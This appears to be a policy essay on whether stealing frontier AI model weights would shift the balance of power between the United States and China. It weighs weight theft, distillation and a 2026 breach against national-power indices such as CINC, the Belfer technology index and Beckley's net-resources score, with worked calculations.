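# Does a Stolen AI Model Shift the Balance of National Power?

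## Stolen weights and the question of national power

Model weights are the learned numbers that make a trained AI model work. Anyone who copies them can run the model on suitable hardware without the permission of the company that built it, and members of the US Congress regard the weights of American models as a national asset that China might steal. On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, the Democratic congressman who represents Silicon Valley, wrote to five AI companies that such a theft could wipe out America's AI lead "with the stroke of a keyboard". His warning concerns a lead in one technology. It is harder to say whether the theft would also shift the balance of power between the United States and China, because a country's power also depends on its economy, its armed forces and much else that can't be stolen by copying files.

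Khanna sent the letters to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to obtain the companies' weights illegally, and for an account of their defences, according to Alper in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, the French version of a Reuters story. Khanna added that no country's security and economic prospects had ever depended so heavily on the cybersecurity of a handful of companies. Two Republican senators, Grassley and Banks, had raised the same worry when they wrote to nine firms on 30 April. Their questions included whether the firms could prevent Chinese actors from stealing their models (Office of Senator Banks, 2026).

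*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, goes further than Khanna. It says adversaries who steal weights "could erase potentially years of technological advantage" and so endanger a country's competitiveness. This extends the claim from a country's lead in AI to its overall standing, a step that needs its own argument.

### What a thief copies

RAND, an American research organisation, counts a model as a frontier model if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models at the time of its development, so the label passes to new models every few months. The frontier models discussed here are mostly language models, which turn text into lists of numbers, multiply them by the model's weights in a long series of steps, and turn the result into a prediction of the next piece of text. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are useless. During training, computers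 run the model over an enormous body of text, compare each prediction with what actually came next, and adjust every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. Later rounds of training adjust the weights again to favour answers that solve problems or that people prefer.

A trained model's weights hold what it has learned, and running the model to get work out of it is called inference. Training and inference both use computing power, or compute, most of it from specialised chips in data centres. Training is a huge expense that the developer pays once per model, while inference costs a little for every answer, so its total cost grows with use.

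*AI Security Priorities* puts the cost of a frontier model at hundreds of millions of dollars in compute, data and engineering. That spending produces a set of files. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, published the full weights of its model Kimi K3 in 2026. According to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, there are 2.8 trillion of them, which take up 2.8 to 5.6 terabytes at the common sizes of one or two bytes per weight. A single large hard drive can hold them, and a ten-gigabit connection can transfer them in roughly forty to seventy-five minutes. A careful thief would move the files more slowly to avoid notice, but copying them would still cost next to nothing.

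Copying also leaves the original in place. When an army captures a steelworks, one side gains what the other loses. After a weight theft, the leading state, the country whose model the thief copied, still has its model, data centres and engineers. It has lost only exclusive possession of the model. The gap narrows because the acquiring state, the country that now holds the copy, has become more capable.

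A stolen model still needs hardware to run on. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), poorer countries can get past part of the hardware barrier by using weights trained elsewhere, but they download smaller versions that fit the machines they have. The paper also cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the price of inference at the level of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. That decline helps most with running old models, but a thief who takes a frontier model has to pay the running costs of a new one.

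### Other ways to get a rival's AI

American politicians use the word "theft" for several different acts, including copying a model without taking its weights. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which Representative Bill Huizenga proposed in April 2026, would direct the government to identify Chinese and Russian entities that copy American models by querying them, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*.

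Distillation is the technique of training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The distiller sends the teacher a great many questions and trains the student to reproduce the answers, which gives the student part of the teacher's ability. The distiller still needs a model of its own to start from and the compute to train it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, explains that distillation cannot by itself advance the frontier, because the student learns only from what the teacher already does. Most of the American accusations against Chinese firms are of distillation. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic complained that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had put 16 million exchanges through its Claude model from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Nextgov's *House panels probe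 Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026).

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, so no one has to steal them. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that these open-weight models run on users' own hardware, where the developer cannot monitor what people do with them, and that users can remove the safety constraints. A thief with a closed model's weights has the same freedom. But an open-weight model becomes available to everyone on the same day, so any advantage one state gains over another comes from what it can do with the model, whereas stolen weights go only to the thief, at least until the thief passes them on.

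A rival may also seek training methods: the code, the choice and preparation of data, and the engineers' knowledge of which approaches failed. These help it build its next model, whereas stolen weights give it a copy of an existing one.

Criminals, meanwhile, steal access to models. In what security firms call LLMjacking, they take an organisation's login credentials, run models at its expense and resell access. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that Google's incident responders saw fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day. The thief loses access when the victim revokes the credentials, and keeps no copy of the model.

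### The public record

Few cases of weight theft are known. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed and publicly documented case as of December 2025. Nine months later, Alper, reporting on Khanna's letters, wrote that few cases had come to light. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) had strong reason to publicise one. In a joint report of 20 November 2026, it calls Chinese open-weight models a deliberate strategy to make the world dependent on China, and holds that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Yet the committee does not allege a theft of weights in any of the report's five headline findings. The report has a classified annex, so the public text may not contain everything the committee knows.

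The nearest thing to a weight theft since Khanna wrote is a pair of intrusions at Fireworks AI, a Californian company that runs models for more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October 2026, Fireworks found someone using its internal credentials without permission. It said at first that it had no evidence of access to customers' models. On 9 November, after an outside investigation, it said the intruder had reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, as quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), a security engineer's timeline, instead gives the last item as "incomplete model weights". Inc. Russia's account lists model weights among the compromised data without describing them as incomplete. In the second intrusion, on 24 October, the attacker came in through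 a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines.

This is very different from what Khanna fears. Fireworks attributes the early October breach to a criminal group seeking money, and Greig also describes the group as financially motivated and well known. Fireworks sells access to open models rather than developing frontier ones, so the weights it held for customers were probably mostly adapted versions of models that anyone can download. The intruder did not get complete weights.

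The Fireworks case shows why a thin public record is weak evidence that few thefts have occurred. The company needed a month and an outside firm to learn that its intruder had reached model weights. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a victim with poor logs may never notice. A company that does notice has to consider its customers and investors before disclosing the theft, and an intelligence service that learns of one will often keep it secret to protect its source. Some frontier weights may already have been stolen, though the public evidence includes no confirmed case.

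### What counts as power

Judging whether a theft shifts national power requires a definition of power, and political scientists have two main ones. The first defines power as the resources a state can draw on, such as wealth, armed forces and technology. The second defines it by outcomes, so a state is powerful to the extent that it gets its way with other states. The outcome definition is closer to ordinary speech and also more logical, since nobody would care about resources that never produced results.

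In *The Power of Nations* (2018), the American political scientist Michael Beckley prefers to measure power by resources rather than outcomes, largely for practical reasons. Judging outcomes requires knowing what each government really wanted, which governments conceal, and what would have happened without the pressure, which nobody observes. Outcomes are also known only after a contest, too late for anyone who has to plan for one, whereas resources can be counted beforehand. Beckley argues that more resources make success more likely but don't guarantee it, and he checks his measure against past wars and disputes.

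The Vietnam War is a hard case for this view. The United States had a far larger economy than North Vietnam, nuclear weapons, and control of the sea and most of the air. Yet it withdrew its combat troops in 1973, and the North Vietnamese army took Saigon in April 1975. Anyone who measures power by outcomes has to call North Vietnam the more powerful state in this case. Few people would accept that verdict for any other purpose, since North Vietnam could not have threatened American territory and the United States remained a superpower after its defeat. A defender of measuring power by resources explains the result by stakes and restraint. Hanoi was fighting to unify its own country, while Washington was fighting for a distant ally with part of its forces and was wary of bringing China into the war. That seems right, but if will and stakes can outweigh so large a material advantage, then a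 count of resources gives the odds over many contests and is a rather weak guide to any particular one.

The resource definition of power is still the one to use for stolen weights, because no crisis has yet tested what a stolen frontier model is worth to the state that holds it. But the definition can easily overstate the gain if the model is counted at full value from the day of the theft, since the state may lack the chips to run it widely or the organisations to make use of it.

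With power understood this way, Khanna's warning could mean three things, and any of them could be true while the others are false.

The claim that a stolen model shifts the balance of national power could mean that the theft changes AI capability, which is one component of that power. This is almost certainly true. The acquiring state reaches model parity, which means only that each side's best AI model is equally capable. How big a change that is depends on how far behind the acquiring state was. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), open-weight models catch up with closed ones in only a few months, which seems to conflict with the "years" of advantage in *AI Security Priorities*. Both could be right if American companies keep their best models from the public, so that the lead is longer than it looks, or if much of the catching up is distillation, which stops working when the stronger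 model's outputs are no longer available. But a state that trails by a few months and already learns from its rival's outputs gains much less from the stolen weights than one that starts with nothing.

Or it could mean that the theft changes the aggregate, the total obtained by combining all the components of power. This depends on the rule for combining them, and on whether AI adds to a country's other strengths or multiplies them. If a better model is one item among many, the total hardly changes. If it makes every factory and staff headquarters work better, the total could change a great deal, though only as fast as factories and headquarters adapt.

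Finally, the theft may change the perceived balance, meaning how governments and publics believe power is distributed. Leaders rely on these beliefs when they choose allies, set military budgets and decide whether to risk a war, and the beliefs can overstate or understate a state's actual power. An undetected theft changes what the acquiring state can do without changing its rival's opinion, and a false report can change that opinion when no theft has occurred. Khanna was already writing about the loss of the American lead when there was no publicly confirmed case of a government stealing a frontier model's weights.

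## How composite indices count power

Judging whether stolen weights change a country's total power requires a measure of that total. Political scientists mostly use a composite index, a single score that combines several indicators under a fixed rule. The index they use most often contains nothing about AI, so a theft barely affects it. Some newer indices do count AI, and depending on the rule, the same theft can raise a state's score by two-fifths or leave it unchanged.

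### The Composite Index of National Capability

The Composite Index of National Capability, or CINC, comes from the Correlates of War project, which the American political scientist J. David Singer started in the 1960s to study war statistically. *The Balance of Power and War*, an online textbook chapter, reports that Google Scholar has 1,200 results for "CINC score" between 2000 and 2025, and that studies of conflict that don't use the measure are hard to find.

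CINC has six indicators. Total population and urban population represent a country's people, iron and steel output and energy consumption represent its industry, and military spending and military personnel represent its armed forces. According to Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (NMC) Data Documentation* (2017), the calculation has three steps. The researchers add up each indicator across all the states in the world for a given year. They divide each state's figure by that total to get its world share, so a state with 300,000 soldiers in a world of 20 million has a share of 0.015. Then they average the state's six shares, giving each the same weight:

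CINC = (total population share + urban population share + iron and steel share + energy share + military spending share + military personnel share) / 6

A state with shares of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.076 scores 0.031, meaning it holds about 3 percent of the world's material capabilities. If a figure is missing, the researchers average the remaining shares.

In 2007 China scored 0.199 and the United States 0.142, and India was third at 0.073. The current release, Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, extends the series to 2022. China's lead has very probably grown since 2007, because Chinese mills now make more than half of the world's steel. A country that makes half the world's steel gets 0.083 from that indicator alone, which is more than half of the American score for 2007.

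By this measure, stealing an American model could not help China close a gap with the United States, because China was already ahead fifteen years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The theft would also leave the score almost unchanged. Copying a set of files adds no people, steel or soldiers. Running the model uses electricity, which the index counts only as energy consumption. A data centre that draws one gigawatt all year uses about 0.03 exajoules of electricity, and generating that much from fuel takes two or three times as much energy. The world consumes roughly 600 exajoules a year. The data centre would therefore raise the country's share of world energy consumption by about 0.0001 and its CINC score by about 0.00002, as would an aluminium smelter that used the same amount of electricity.

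Over a longer period, a good model might help a country make more steel or pay for a larger army, which would raise its CINC score. The score could also fall, because the military personnel figure covers only troops under the national government's command who were ready for combat on 1 January, according to Our World in Data's *Military personnel* (2026). A state that replaced 100,000 troops with AI-guided drones would have a lower score unless it spent enough on the drones to make up the difference.

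These results follow from Correlates of War's deliberate choice to leave out political institutions and the competence of a country's security officials. The project accepts that both affect "the efficiency with which the basic material capabilities are utilized", but does not count them as capabilities themselves. A frontier model that helped engineers and staff officers do their existing jobs better would have much the same effect, so even a researcher who thought it very important would have a reason to leave it out of CINC.

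### Two centuries on one scale

The best defence of CINC is that it covers every state since 1816. The Correlates of War project chose indicators that were meaningful at any given time and roughly comparable across the whole period. This ruled out many indicators, even for the decades after the First World War, when statistics improved. A researcher who wants to know whether wars follow shifts in power needs many shifts and many wars, and a measure that starts with the invention of the transistor would cover too few of them. An AI indicator would be zero for every country for nearly all of the period.

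Correlates of War warns on its data page that each of the six indicators has peculiarities that limit comparison across years. For example, the minimum size of a city counted in urban population rose from 100,000 people to 300,000 in 2002. The iron and steel series counts iron in its early years and steel later.

The same indicator can also mean different things in different periods. In 1900, steel went into railways, guns and battleships, so steel output was a fair guide to a country's capacity for war. Today, steel may go into apartment blocks that nobody lives in. Correlates of War assumes that equal amounts of an indicator contribute equally to capability, and concedes that this assumption is "sometimes questionable". Beckley's main complaint is that CINC counts a country's resources without subtracting what its population consumes.

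A data-entry mistake shows how much one indicator can matter. An earlier release of the data set gave Russia 15.2 million military personnel in 2000 instead of about one million. Correcting that number, one of some 72,000 in the data set, cut Russia's score from 0.11 to 0.05. Each indicator is only a sixth of the total, but a large jump in a state's world share of one indicator can still change its score substantially. A state's share of the world's best AI could jump that much in a year, unlike its share of population or steel output.

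Suppose CINC had a seventh, equally weighted indicator for a country's share of the world's frontier AI capability, and the United States held all of it. Using 2007 scores for the other six indicators, the United States would score 0.26 and China 0.17. If China then stole the best model and each country held half of the capability, China would move from second place to first, with a score of 0.24 to the United States' 0.19.

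This result depends almost entirely on the assumption that China starts with nothing. If the split before the theft were 55 to 45, the theft would move each country's score by only 0.007, and China would have been ahead anyway. The length of the American lead, which is in dispute, matters much more here than the theft itself.

In both versions the American score falls, although the United States still has its model. World shares always add up to one, so the index treats copying as a transfer. This is defensible for comparing the strength of two rivals, but it would be misleading as a description of what the United States can do.

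### Indices that count technology or weapons

*The Balance of Power and War* finds that CINC and its rivals correlate strongly, so the choice between them is unlikely to make a massive difference to a researcher's results. That agreement is useful in a study of two hundred states, but less so in a comparison of the United States and China. CINC had China well ahead in 2007, while the Asia Power Index of the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, scored the United States at 80.5 and China at 73.7 in 2025. The Lowy index's 131 indicators include measures of alliances and diplomatic influence, where the United States is strong.

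The University of Denver's Pardee Center produces another broad measure, the Global Power Index. *Measuring and Forecasting the Rise of China* (Moyer, Meisel and Matthews, 2022), also from the university, builds a new multidimensional measure of national capabilities and forecasts it for China and the United States under 29 scenarios. It notes that some analysts think China has already overtaken the United States, while others think this is unlikely to happen this century. Part of that disagreement must come from the choice of measure, since China is already ahead on CINC.

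Adding technology to an index doesn't guarantee that a stolen model will count. Index builders need figures for many countries over many years, and the obvious ones for technology are research spending and patents. A thief doesn't patent what it steals, and its research spending may even fall because it no longer has to pay to develop what it took. Weapons counts have a similar limit. The political scientist Mark Souva's Material Military Power index, which measures only military strength, would not reflect the theft of a language model until the model helped its new owner build more or better weapons.

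Rosenbach, Baltussen and colleagues (2025) scored 25 countries on five technologies in the *Critical and Emerging Technologies Index*, published by the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard. Semiconductors carry 35 percent of the total, AI 25, biotechnology 20, space 15 and quantum technology 5. To set these weights, they rated each technology from one to five on six criteria, including its contribution to GDP and its military and civilian uses. They call the weights provisional and let users of the online version change them.

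The AI score has eight pillars. Economic resources and human capital weigh the most, and regulation and international standing weigh the least. The other four are algorithms, computing power, data, and the accuracy of a country's top models. A stolen model would show up mainly in model accuracy. If all eight pillars weighed the same, model accuracy would account for about 3 of the whole index's 100 points. It can't account for more than about 8, because economic resources and human capital each outweigh it.

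Rosenbach and colleagues put Europe's total at roughly half of America's and two-thirds of China's, which makes China's about three-quarters of America's, a gap of perhaps twenty points. If the pillars are weighted equally, a theft that took China from the bottom of the accuracy scale to the top would close less than a fifth of that gap, and China started well above the bottom. The theft would not raise China's score on semiconductors, the most heavily weighted item in the index, or on computing power.

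Even this probably overstates the effect. The accuracy pillar draws on how often a country's models beat others across a range of tests, and the United States does well partly because it has so many good models. A stolen model would add only one entry, or none if the thief kept it secret, as a sensible government would.

The Belfer study is also inconsistent about computing power, in a way that matters for stolen weights. Rosenbach and colleagues write that India and Brazil have strong human capital and data but can't take full advantage of them because they lack computing power. This treats computing power as a bottleneck, which seems right to me as a matter of engineering. The index contradicts this because it is a weighted sum, so a high score for data can make up for a low score for computing power.

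### When one component can replace another

In an illustrative case, AI strength has three components: the quality of a state's best model, its compute, and its integration, meaning how far its companies and armed forces have built AI into their work. The leading state scores 1 on all three. The acquiring state scores 0.5 on the model, 0.3 on compute and 0.4 on integration. It then steals the leading state's model, which raises its model score to 1. The leading state's total is 1 whichever rule combines the scores, but the acquiring state's total depends on the rule.

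| Rule | Before the theft | After the theft | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.40 | 0.57 | A strong component fully makes up for a weak one |
| Geometric mean | 0.39 | 0.49 | A strong component partly makes up for a weak one |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.30 | A strong component can't make up for a weak one |

The average adds the three scores and divides by three. Raising the model score by half a point therefore raises the average by 0.17, whatever the other two scores are. A state with no chips and no organisation able to use AI would go from 0 to 0.33 by stealing the model. It would then count as one-third as strong in AI as the leading state, even though it couldn't use the model.

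The geometric mean multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root. Doubling the model score multiplies the total by about 1.26, so the theft adds more to the total of a state that already has chips and capable organisations, and a state with no chips stays at zero.

Under the minimum, the total equals the lowest score. Compute was the acquiring state's weakest component before the theft and still is, so the total does not change immediately. The theft does raise the highest total the state can later reach, from 0.5 to 1. Its own model would have held the total to 0.5 however many chips it bought, and reaching 1 with the stolen model still requires raising the other two components to 1.

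Taking the minimum of a state's scores can show a larger gain from theft than averaging them. Suppose a state has plenty of chips and well-prepared organisations but a poor model, and scores 0.2 on the model, 0.8 on compute and 0.7 on integration. Stealing the best model raises its model score to 1, which increases its average by 0.27, its geometric mean by 0.34 and its minimum by 0.5. The minimum rises most because it doesn't let strong scores offset a weak one, and the theft removes the only weak score.

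These three rules are cases or limits of one formula, which raises each score to the power p, averages the results, and takes the pth root. Setting p to 1 gives the average, letting p approach 0 gives the geometric mean, and letting it fall towards minus infinity gives the minimum. At p = −1, between the geometric mean and the minimum, the acquiring state's score in the first example rises from 0.38 to 0.44. Choosing a rule means estimating how easily one component can replace another, and index builders usually do this without saying so. CINC and the Belfer index both use p = 1, with equal weights in CINC and unequal ones in the Belfer index.

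For AI the right value is probably somewhat below zero. A model produces nothing without chips, which rules out the average. The minimum is too strict, because a better model gets more out of the same chips. If it solves a problem on the first attempt where a weaker one needed ten, the effect is like giving its owner more compute. This judgement applies only to AI, and we can't infer from it whether a large navy, for example, can make up for a small population.

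The result depends on the starting score as well as the rule. A model that trails the best one by six months might score 0.5 or 0.9, depending on the test. If it starts at 0.9, the theft raises the average only from 0.53 to 0.57 and the geometric mean from 0.48 to 0.49. These figures describe AI strength alone. In an index that gave AI a quarter of the weight, as the Belfer index does, the gain of 0.17 in the first example would shrink to 0.04.

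Some evidence from real disputes suggests that the combining rule matters. In *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, Carroll and Kenkel (2019) tested how well the capability ratio, the standard way to compare two states with CINC, predicts the outcomes of militarised disputes. They found it "barely better than random guessing". They then used machine learning to build a replacement, the Dispute Outcome Expectations score, from the same underlying data. *The Balance of Power and War* describes the method as treating each CINC component as a separate predictor and estimating the probability that one state would beat the other.

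The new score predicted outcomes about ten times better than the capability ratio. When Carroll and Kenkel reran 18 earlier studies that had used the standard measure as a control, substituting their own score usually improved the fit, including on data the models had not seen. The gain may still be modest, because the capability ratio improved predictions very little, and the data don't measure how much each side cares about winning. But both scores used the same data, so the gain must have come from dropping the fixed formula, which averaged the six numbers and lost some of their information about who wins.

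The Correlates of War project can fairly reply that it never meant CINC to be the best predictor of success in diplomacy, crisis or war. It wanted to capture what scholars agreed were the main material capabilities, and it left their link to success as a question for research. The criticism applies more strongly to the many researchers who have used the ratio as though it measured the odds of winning.

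Carroll and Kenkel's method uses past disputes to estimate how capabilities combine. It can't yet show how AI combines with other capabilities, because no past dispute is known to have involved a stolen frontier model.

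## Net resources and the case against gross measures

Carroll and Kenkel kept CINC's six indicators and changed the rule for combining them, but Beckley (2018), in *The Power of Nations*, objects to the indicators themselves. Population, steel output and troop numbers are gross measures, and so is gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. These measures include what a country makes and fields but don't subtract what it has to spend to keep itself running. Beckley argues that a country can use only its net resources, what remains after those costs, in a contest with another state. If he is right, a stolen model matters to national power only so far as it adds to net resources.

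### The costs of running a country

Beckley sorts the costs into three kinds. Production costs are the costs of making things, including the raw materials used up and the damage from pollution. Welfare costs are the costs of keeping the population alive and able to work, through food, health care, schooling and pensions. Security costs are the costs of policing the country and protecting its people.

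GDP includes most of this spending. A meal that keeps a farm labourer alive adds to GDP, as does a prison guard's wage or the bill for cleaning a river that a factory has poisoned. Statisticians subtract the materials that firms buy from one another, but not the costs of worn-out machinery, pollution, or a steelworks that never finds customers. CINC is worse, because it counts some costs as strengths. Half a billion people in deep poverty raise a country's score through the population indicator, though they consume nearly everything they produce. A soldier who spends his career guarding a restless province counts as much as one the government could send abroad.

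These burdens grow with the number of people, so gross measures are most misleading for countries that are both large and poor. Reardon (2019), in *H-Diplo/ISSF Article Review 122*, a generally favourable review of Beckley's article, explains that such states usually have to spend most of their resources on even a low standard of welfare. North Korea takes more from its people than most governments do to pay for its army, but any government that does this eventually puts its own stability at risk. Beckley applied the argument to China in his book *Unrivaled*. According to Layne's summary in *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, subsidies to loss-making firms and the cost of supporting a fifth of the world's people consume most of what China produces.

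Ideally, a researcher would list every country's assets and costs, but Reardon points out that no existing data set would allow this for enough states and years. Beckley therefore multiplies GDP by GDP per person, a substitute he credits to the economic historian Paul Bairoch. GDP represents a country's size, and GDP per person represents its efficiency, since people who each produce a lot have more to spare after meeting their own needs. Beckley calls the formula a "primitive proxy", according to *The Topography of Geopolitics*, an essay by Shaw, a New Zealand army officer, that extends the calculation to more years.

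Because GDP is population times GDP per person, the score can take three equivalent forms:

score = GDP × GDP per person = population × (GDP per person)² = GDP² / population

A larger population raises a country's score if income per person is held fixed, but lowers it if GDP is, because the same output has to support more people.

In 1870, for example, China's GDP was about $190 billion in 1990 dollars and Britain's was about $100 billion, according to estimates by the economist Angus Maddison. By GDP, China was nearly twice as strong. But output per person was roughly $530 in China and $3,190 in Britain, and multiplying GDP by output per person puts Britain a little more than three times ahead. Britain had already defeated China in the Opium Wars of 1839–42 and 1856–60, so in this case the net score is much closer to what happened.

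### The Soviet case

Beckley compared the net score with GDP and CINC in several long rivalries where the measures disagreed: Britain and China, Japan and China, Germany and Russia before the First World War, and the United States and the Soviet Union. Reardon finds these case studies by far the most revealing part of the article and thinks the net score fits the history better in each of them.

The Soviet case is the most useful for thinking about China now. By the 1970s the Soviet Union led the United States on most gross measures, including population, steel and soldiers. Shaw dates the Soviet lead on CINC from the late 1960s, and it lasted until the Soviet Union collapsed. Some American estimates at the time also put the Soviets ahead in important areas of military and industrial capacity.

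Reardon describes Soviet welfare demands and aid to Eastern bloc allies outpacing gains in production and technology. The Soviet Union spent 2 to 3 percent of its GDP on military research and development, yet it trailed the United States by a generation or more in fifteen of the twenty most critical military technologies. Its position had long been declining on net measures while still rising on gross ones.

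GDP is also a gross measure, but the Soviet Union never led the United States on it. Lind (2024), a political scientist at Dartmouth College, estimates that Soviet GDP was about 44 percent of American GDP at its peak. Someone comparing only GDP in 1975 would have correctly predicted the winner of the Cold War. The Soviet case is therefore strong evidence against measuring power by steel output and troop numbers, but much weaker evidence against using GDP.

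The net score makes the American lead look much larger. Soviet GDP was 44 percent of American GDP and the Soviet population was nearly a fifth larger, so the Soviet net score was about a sixth of the American one. Yet the Soviet Union kept the United States in an expensive and dangerous rivalry for four decades. Shaw makes the same point about Japan, which had far smaller net resources than the United States in 1941 but mobilised nearly everything it had.

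Lind compared each great power from 1820 to 1990 with the leading state of its day, decade by decade, using a list that historians and political scientists broadly agree on. The median great power had 15 percent of the leader's net score, and the middle half had between 8 and 28 percent. She concludes that whether China will overtake the United States is the wrong benchmark, because a state can mount a serious challenge long before it catches up. This weakens one version of the worry about stolen weights. If China can already compete with a much lower score, a theft that left it still well behind would not turn a harmless state into a dangerous one.

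### How well the net score predicts winners

Beckley also tested how often the side with the higher score won in 54 wars between two states. The side ahead on the net measure, GDP times GDP per person, won 78 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for the side ahead on CINC and 68 percent for the side ahead on GDP. A coin toss would be right about half the time. In 276 militarised disputes, which include threats and shows of force as well as fighting, the side ahead on the net measure won 70 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for CINC and 64 percent for GDP.

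These success rates seem to conflict with Carroll and Kenkel's finding that the CINC ratio predicts outcomes barely better than guesswork, probably because the tests differ. Most militarised disputes end in stalemate. Carroll and Kenkel tried to predict stalemates as well as victories, whereas Beckley considered only who won.

Finally, Beckley reran the statistical models from 24 published studies that had used CINC, with his own score in its place, and compared how well the two versions fit the data. The fit improved in 17 of the studies. If the two measures were equally good, chance would produce 17 or more improvements about 3% of the time. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because studies of war tend to draw on the same wars and so are not independent.

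The difference between 78 and 70 percent of 54 wars is only about four wars, so recoding two or three outcomes could remove most of it. The dispute result is a little more robust, with a difference of about 17 disputes out of 276. Reardon calls that improvement important yet modest, and less than he would expect if gross measures were as badly flawed as Beckley says. He suspects that the net score does better mainly in cases involving large, relatively poor states such as Russia and China, and that gross measures may be adequate for the rest.

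Governments usually avoid wars they expect to lose, so the wars that do take place include an unusual number in which the weaker side had some reason for hope, such as fighting close to home or caring more about the result. This probably makes every measure of resources worse at predicting who wins. It is hard to know whether this selection also favours one measure over another, because the avoided wars have no outcomes to compare.

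Lind's work only partly supports the net score. She tested which measures reproduce the agreed list of great powers without adding countries that don't belong on it. The net score passed, but so did plain GDP, so her test gives no reason to prefer one to the other. GDP per person failed on its own, because many rich countries are not great powers and some great powers were not rich. Before the Second World War, for example, Japan built a huge, modern military even though its GDP per person was at or below the bottom of the normal range for great powers.

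That is a problem for any formula that uses income per person to represent technical skill and good organisation. According to Layne, the political scientist Emma Ashford credits Beckley in *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled* with exposing the flaws in existing measures but finds limits in his own framework too. Kitchen (2026), in a study for the Carnegie Endowment, warns more generally that rankings and dashboards of national power can produce false confidence. Beckley calls his own formula primitive, which suggests he would agree, at least that its results should not be trusted to the second decimal place.

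### Does the formula penalise population too much?

Anders, Fariss and Markowitz proposed another net measure in 2020, called Surplus Domestic Product. *The Balance of Power and War* defines it as GDP minus the minimum spending that would keep the population alive at bare subsistence:

Surplus Domestic Product = GDP − (population × cost of subsistence per person)

The reasoning is the same as Beckley's, that people have to eat before the government can buy weapons, but the measures deduct very different amounts.

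The two measures give similar results for poor countries. With subsistence at $400 per person a year in 1990 dollars, a figure Maddison often used, China had about $47 billion left over in 1870 and Britain had about $88 billion. Britain leads by almost two to one on Surplus Domestic Product and three to one on Beckley's score.

Beckley's score and Surplus Domestic Product diverge as countries get richer, because the cost of bare subsistence stays the same while income rises. Suppose one country has 100 million people who each produce $40,000 a year, and another has 400 million who each produce $20,000. The larger country has twice the GDP, $8 trillion to $4 trillion. The two are equal on Beckley's score, because quadrupling the population makes up for halving the income. On Surplus Domestic Product, with subsistence at $1,100 a year, or about three dollars a day, the larger country has $7.6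 trillion left after subsistence and the smaller one has $3.9 trillion.

Surplus Domestic Product deducts too little, because a government whose citizens are used to $20,000 a year could not cut them to three dollars a day without a revolt. Beckley's score seems to deduct too much. It implies that the larger country's extra $4 trillion of output gives it no advantage, even in a long war, when governments ration food and raise taxes. The right deduction is probably somewhere in between, and it may depend on how long the contest lasts and how much hardship the population will accept. The choice matters a good deal for comparing the United States and China, which have roughly the proportions of this example, with about four Chinese for every American.

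### What a productivity gain does to the score

A stolen model can affect a country's score in Beckley's formula only by raising output. If the population stays the same and the model raises output by a fraction g, GDP and GDP per person both grow by a factor of 1 + g. Their product, the net score, therefore grows by a factor of (1 + g)². A 10 percent gain in output raises GDP by 10 percent but the net score by 21 percent.

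It also makes the gap that the technology has to close much wider. If the leading state's score is R times the acquiring state's and stays still, the acquiring state catches up when (1 + g)² equals R:

g = √R − 1

In October 2025 the International Monetary Fund estimated that year's American GDP at about $30.6 trillion, or $89,600 per person. It put Chinese GDP at $19.4 trillion, or $13,800 per person, at market exchange rates, and at $41.0 trillion, or $29,200 per person, at purchasing power parity (PPP), which adjusts for price differences between countries. The American figures are the same on both measures because the United States is the reference country for PPP.

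The table compares the two countries using those estimates and adds a 2018 ratio that Shaw calculated from the Maddison Project, the database that continues Maddison's work. It assumes that only China's productivity rises.

| Measure | American figure divided by Chinese | Productivity gain China would need to draw level |
|---|---|---|
| GDP, market rates | 1.6 | 58% |
| GDP, PPP | 0.75 | None, already ahead |
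| Surplus Domestic Product, PPP | 0.77 | None, already ahead |
| Net score, market rates | 10.2 | 220% |
| Net score, 2018 (Shaw) | 4.2 | 105% |
| Net score, PPP | 2.3 | 51% |

A large population heavily reduces a country's net score. At PPP, China's output is a third larger than America's, yet China would still need to produce 50 percent more to match America's net score, because it divides its output among four times as many people.

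Market rates and PPP give such different scores because GDP enters the formula twice. Chinese output is worth about 2.1 times as much at PPP as at market rates, so China's net score is about 4.5 times as high, or roughly 2.1 squared. The choice between market rates and PPP changes the score far more than a stolen model plausibly could in its first few years.

PPP is the better guide to what a government can buy at home, such as soldiers' pay, concrete, locally built ships and the food and medicine that make up welfare costs, while market rates are better for what it has to buy abroad. Running a stolen model involves both kinds of spending, because China pays local prices for electricity, buildings and engineers, but world prices or more for any advanced chips it imports.

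Market rates also move for reasons that have little to do with power. Chinese GDP at market rates fell from about three-quarters of the American figure in 2021 to less than two-thirds in 2025 because of high American inflation, falling Chinese prices and a weaker Chinese currency. As a result, the gain China would need on the net score rose from roughly 175 percent to 220 percent, even though its real output had grown faster than America's. PPP is therefore the better choice for a question about long-run strength, though Beckley's critics and supporters could each choose the measure that favors their case.

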